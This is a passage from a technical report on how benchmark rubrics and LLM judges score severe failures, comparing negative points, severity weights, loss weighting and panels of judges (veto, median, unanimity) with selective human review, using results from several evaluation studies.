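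The first rubric for *LegalScope* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, gave too many high scores, and a stricter version penalized ordinary omissions too heavily. The final version removes the caps on the total score that its developers considered unnecessary. An answer that cites no law gets 0 for citations but can still earn limited credit for its argument.

Negative points are a milder way to penalise a severe fault. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains how they work in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, where each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points:

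score = (sum of points for all criteria met) / (total positive points available), limited to the range 0 to 1

An answer's good qualities can still outweigh dangerous advice under this formula. Suppose 40 positive points are available. An answer that earns 36 of them but loses 10 for dangerous advice scores 26/40, or 0.65. A harmless answer that earns 20 points scores 0.50.

Larger penalties make this less likely. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents that summarise clinical research, deducts 6 points for a fabricated citation, more than the 5 points an agent earns for getting both the direction and the size of an effect right. The penalty sizes are one author's draft, which physicians are still reviewing.

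The lower limit of 0 can also hide severe faults. An answer that earns 8 points but loses 10 for a piece of dangerous advice scores 0, and the same answer with three such pieces would also score 0. For this reason, *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, sets no lower limit.

HealthBench's human checks provide little evidence about whether its penalties are the right size. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) notes that physicians recorded only whether each response met each criterion. Their labels can show whether a grader detects dangerous advice, but not whether a 10-point penalty for it is enough.

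Severity weights like those in *LQM* are standard in translation grading. A minor error that affects only fluency may lose a translation just 0.1 points, according to *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025). In *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, prompting LLMs to use a severity scale and calculating scores from their output improved correlation with human judgements of Chinese-to-English translations. This is some evidence that grading by severity helps, but it doesn't show that the LLMs caught more critical errors.

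Weights also magnify mistakes in the severity labels. In the tests by Popov and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 6.1 major errors per passage, about six times as many as a human expert, and only 15.3% of them were correct. At the usual 5 points each, the model would deduct about 31 points per passage for major errors, while the expert would deduct about 5.

Fox and colleagues tested a rule against an average most directly, by applying both to the same verdicts on the clinical notes. The pipeline checked about 38 facts per note, so one missing fact hardly moved the average. The average share of facts present was 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. Flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a cut-off on the average caught 7.6%, both at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

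The researchers devised the rule after seeing these verdicts, but it did at least as well (27.8%) on the 162 omissions they had not used. The rule also uses the severity grades, which a plain average ignores, so some of the gain may come from that extra information. A severity-weighted average would be a fairer comparison. By contrast, Wahi's caps on scores for faulty code left agreement with the reference scores unchanged or slightly lower.

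### Weighting severe failures in training

A developer who trains a grader can make it more costly to miss a severe failure. Training minimises a loss, which is a number that measures the grader's errors, and the developer can multiply the loss on severe failures by a weight w. Suppose the grader estimates the probability p that an output is a severe failure. With the usual loss for such estimates (cross-entropy), the best answer is no longer p but:

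weighted estimate = w × p / (w × p + 1 − p)

If severe failures get a weight w of 10 in training, the grader gives an estimate of 53% for an output that has a 10% chance of being a severe failure, so a cut-off of 50% catches it. But the developer could catch the same output without retraining by lowering the cut-off on the original estimate to 1/(1 + w), or about 9%.

The same is true of scores. In the earlier calibration example, least squares gave a 2.8 to ten severe failures and to ninety milder outputs that the grader couldn't tell apart from them. With a weight of 10 on the severe failures, all 100 would get about 1.9, which is closer to the correct score for the severe failures but further from it for the other ninety. Weighting improves on a lower cut-off only if it leads the grader to learn a way to separate the two groups, such as comparing the dose with the patient's record.

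A fair test would train the same grader with and without the weight, then compare recall on severe failures at the same false-alarm rate. No such test of an LLM judge seems to exist. The closest published work uses weights to correct a count. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of the AICET study, in which 14 LLM judges accepted most of the invalid feedback on student programs. It fits a statistical model that estimates what share of an AI's feedback is valid, using human labels to correct for the judges' leniency.

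The loss for this model weighted matching the judges' measured recall on invalid feedback ten times as heavily as matching their acceptance rate on valid feedback. With human labels for five of the AI models that wrote the feedback, the error for a sixth was about 1.2 percentage points, while the largest error with the best voting rule was 2.8 points. This helps a developer count failures, but it doesn't identify which pieces of feedback are wrong.

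### Combining judges by their worst verdict

If three judges give an output 5, 5 and 1, the mean is 3.7, the median is 5 and the minimum is 1. A developer who wants to avoid false alarms will prefer the median. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, uses the median so that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't decide the result.

The drawback of requiring agreement is that a lone judge who notices a severe failure has no effect. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) describes a panel that counts a translation as faulty only if at least two of three judges find an error. If only one judge notices that a translation reverses the meaning of a passage, the panel labels the translation valid.

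Acting on the worst verdict from a panel of judges catches more failures, and it would be very effective if the judges made independent mistakes. Five such judges that each catch 40% of failures and wrongly flag 3% of good outputs would together catch 92% of failures and wrongly flag 14% of good outputs. With numerical scores, the lowest score tends to fall as the operator adds judges, even for good outputs, so the operator has to reset the cut-off for each panel.

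Real judges gain much less because they miss many of the same failures. Jain and colleagues tested a veto rule that rejects a piece of feedback if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. But 26% of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges. If each judge had independently caught 20% of it, only about 4% would have got past them all.

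About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so out of 1,000 pieces, the veto rule would catch 23 of the 75 invalid ones and wrongly reject 42 valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest single judge, would catch 40 but wrongly reject 150. The researchers chose the four-vote threshold and tested it on the same human labels, so the rule may do worse on new feedback. Those labels also don't separate severe errors from mild ones.

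Judges of a different type may still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 most confident errors of a classifier called Jev and checked three LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) similarly finds that majority votes don't reliably improve on a single judge, because the judges' votes aren't independent.

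Some operators need graders that fail fewer responses, which is the opposite of what a veto does. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 LLM judges that look for failures in MagicSchool's AI tools for schools. Real failures were so rare that almost all flags were false alarms. The team changed most of the judges to fail a response only if every one of up to five repeated runs failed it. They also chose a model for each judge and rewrote many rubrics so that only clear cases fail.

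On 2,482 test cases, these changes reduced the number of flags from 4,002 to 88 and raised precision from 0.6% to 48.9%. The judges also found more real failures, 43 instead of 24. They caught all 570 severe failures that the team had written as a check. Before the changes, recall on these ranged from 73% to 100%, depending on the judge.

The team made all the changes together, so nobody can tell how much the unanimity rule contributed. They also tuned the judges on the same test cases. The severe failures were deliberately obvious, and each judge had only 12 to 79 of them. For the judge with 12, true recall on such cases could be as low as 73.5%. A less obvious failure that only two of three runs catch would pass under the new rule, although the system records split verdicts separately.

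Some of the new rubrics also count a fault only if it dominates the response, so a single tenfold dose in an otherwise good answer would not count. The team exempted the four judges in its most critical category, including the one for student safety. Rohlfs and colleagues consider the unanimity rule reasonable for choosing what analysts review, but not for a moderation system that has to stop harmful responses before users see them.

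The veto and the unanimity rule address different problems. Repeating one judge filters out flags caused by random variation, while adding different judges gives more chances to detect a fault. An operator could run several different judges repeatedly and have a person review any failure that one of them flags consistently, but neither study tested that combination.

### Sending selected cases to people

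Human review can catch a severe failure only if the failure reaches a reviewer. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, propose having a person check critical judgements when automated evaluators disagree. They argue that severity depends on context, and give the example of a surgical patient who once took bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug. The high oxygen levels routine under anaesthesia can cause fatal lung damage in such a patient, even years later. Omitting one old prescription from a risk assessment could therefore be a severe failure.

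If every evaluator overlooks the drug, they all agree, so disagreement won't reveal that failure. Referring only low-confidence cases also misses mistakes that the grader makes confidently. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that kept Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to one of three inexpensive LLM judges. Even with the best possible confidence cut-off, it was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. People would probably correct more of the referred cases than a second model does, but they wouldn't see the confident mistakes either.

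Suppose 1,000 outputs include ten severe failures. The judge grades 100 outputs with low confidence, including four of the failures, and passes the other six failures with high confidence. Reviewing all the low-confidence outputs catches at most four failures. A random sample of 100 from the remaining 900 outputs has a 51% chance of including at least one of the other six. Random checks catch few failures, but they can reveal a kind of failure that the judge always passes, and the operator can then test for it directly.

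People miss severe failures too. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, with similar results for omissions and false statements. Reviewers may do better if the flag tells them what to look for. The clinical-note pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 real notes with a verified omission, and it named the missing fact in 34 of those 45. Checking whether a note records a particular allergy should be much faster than comparing the whole note with the consultation.
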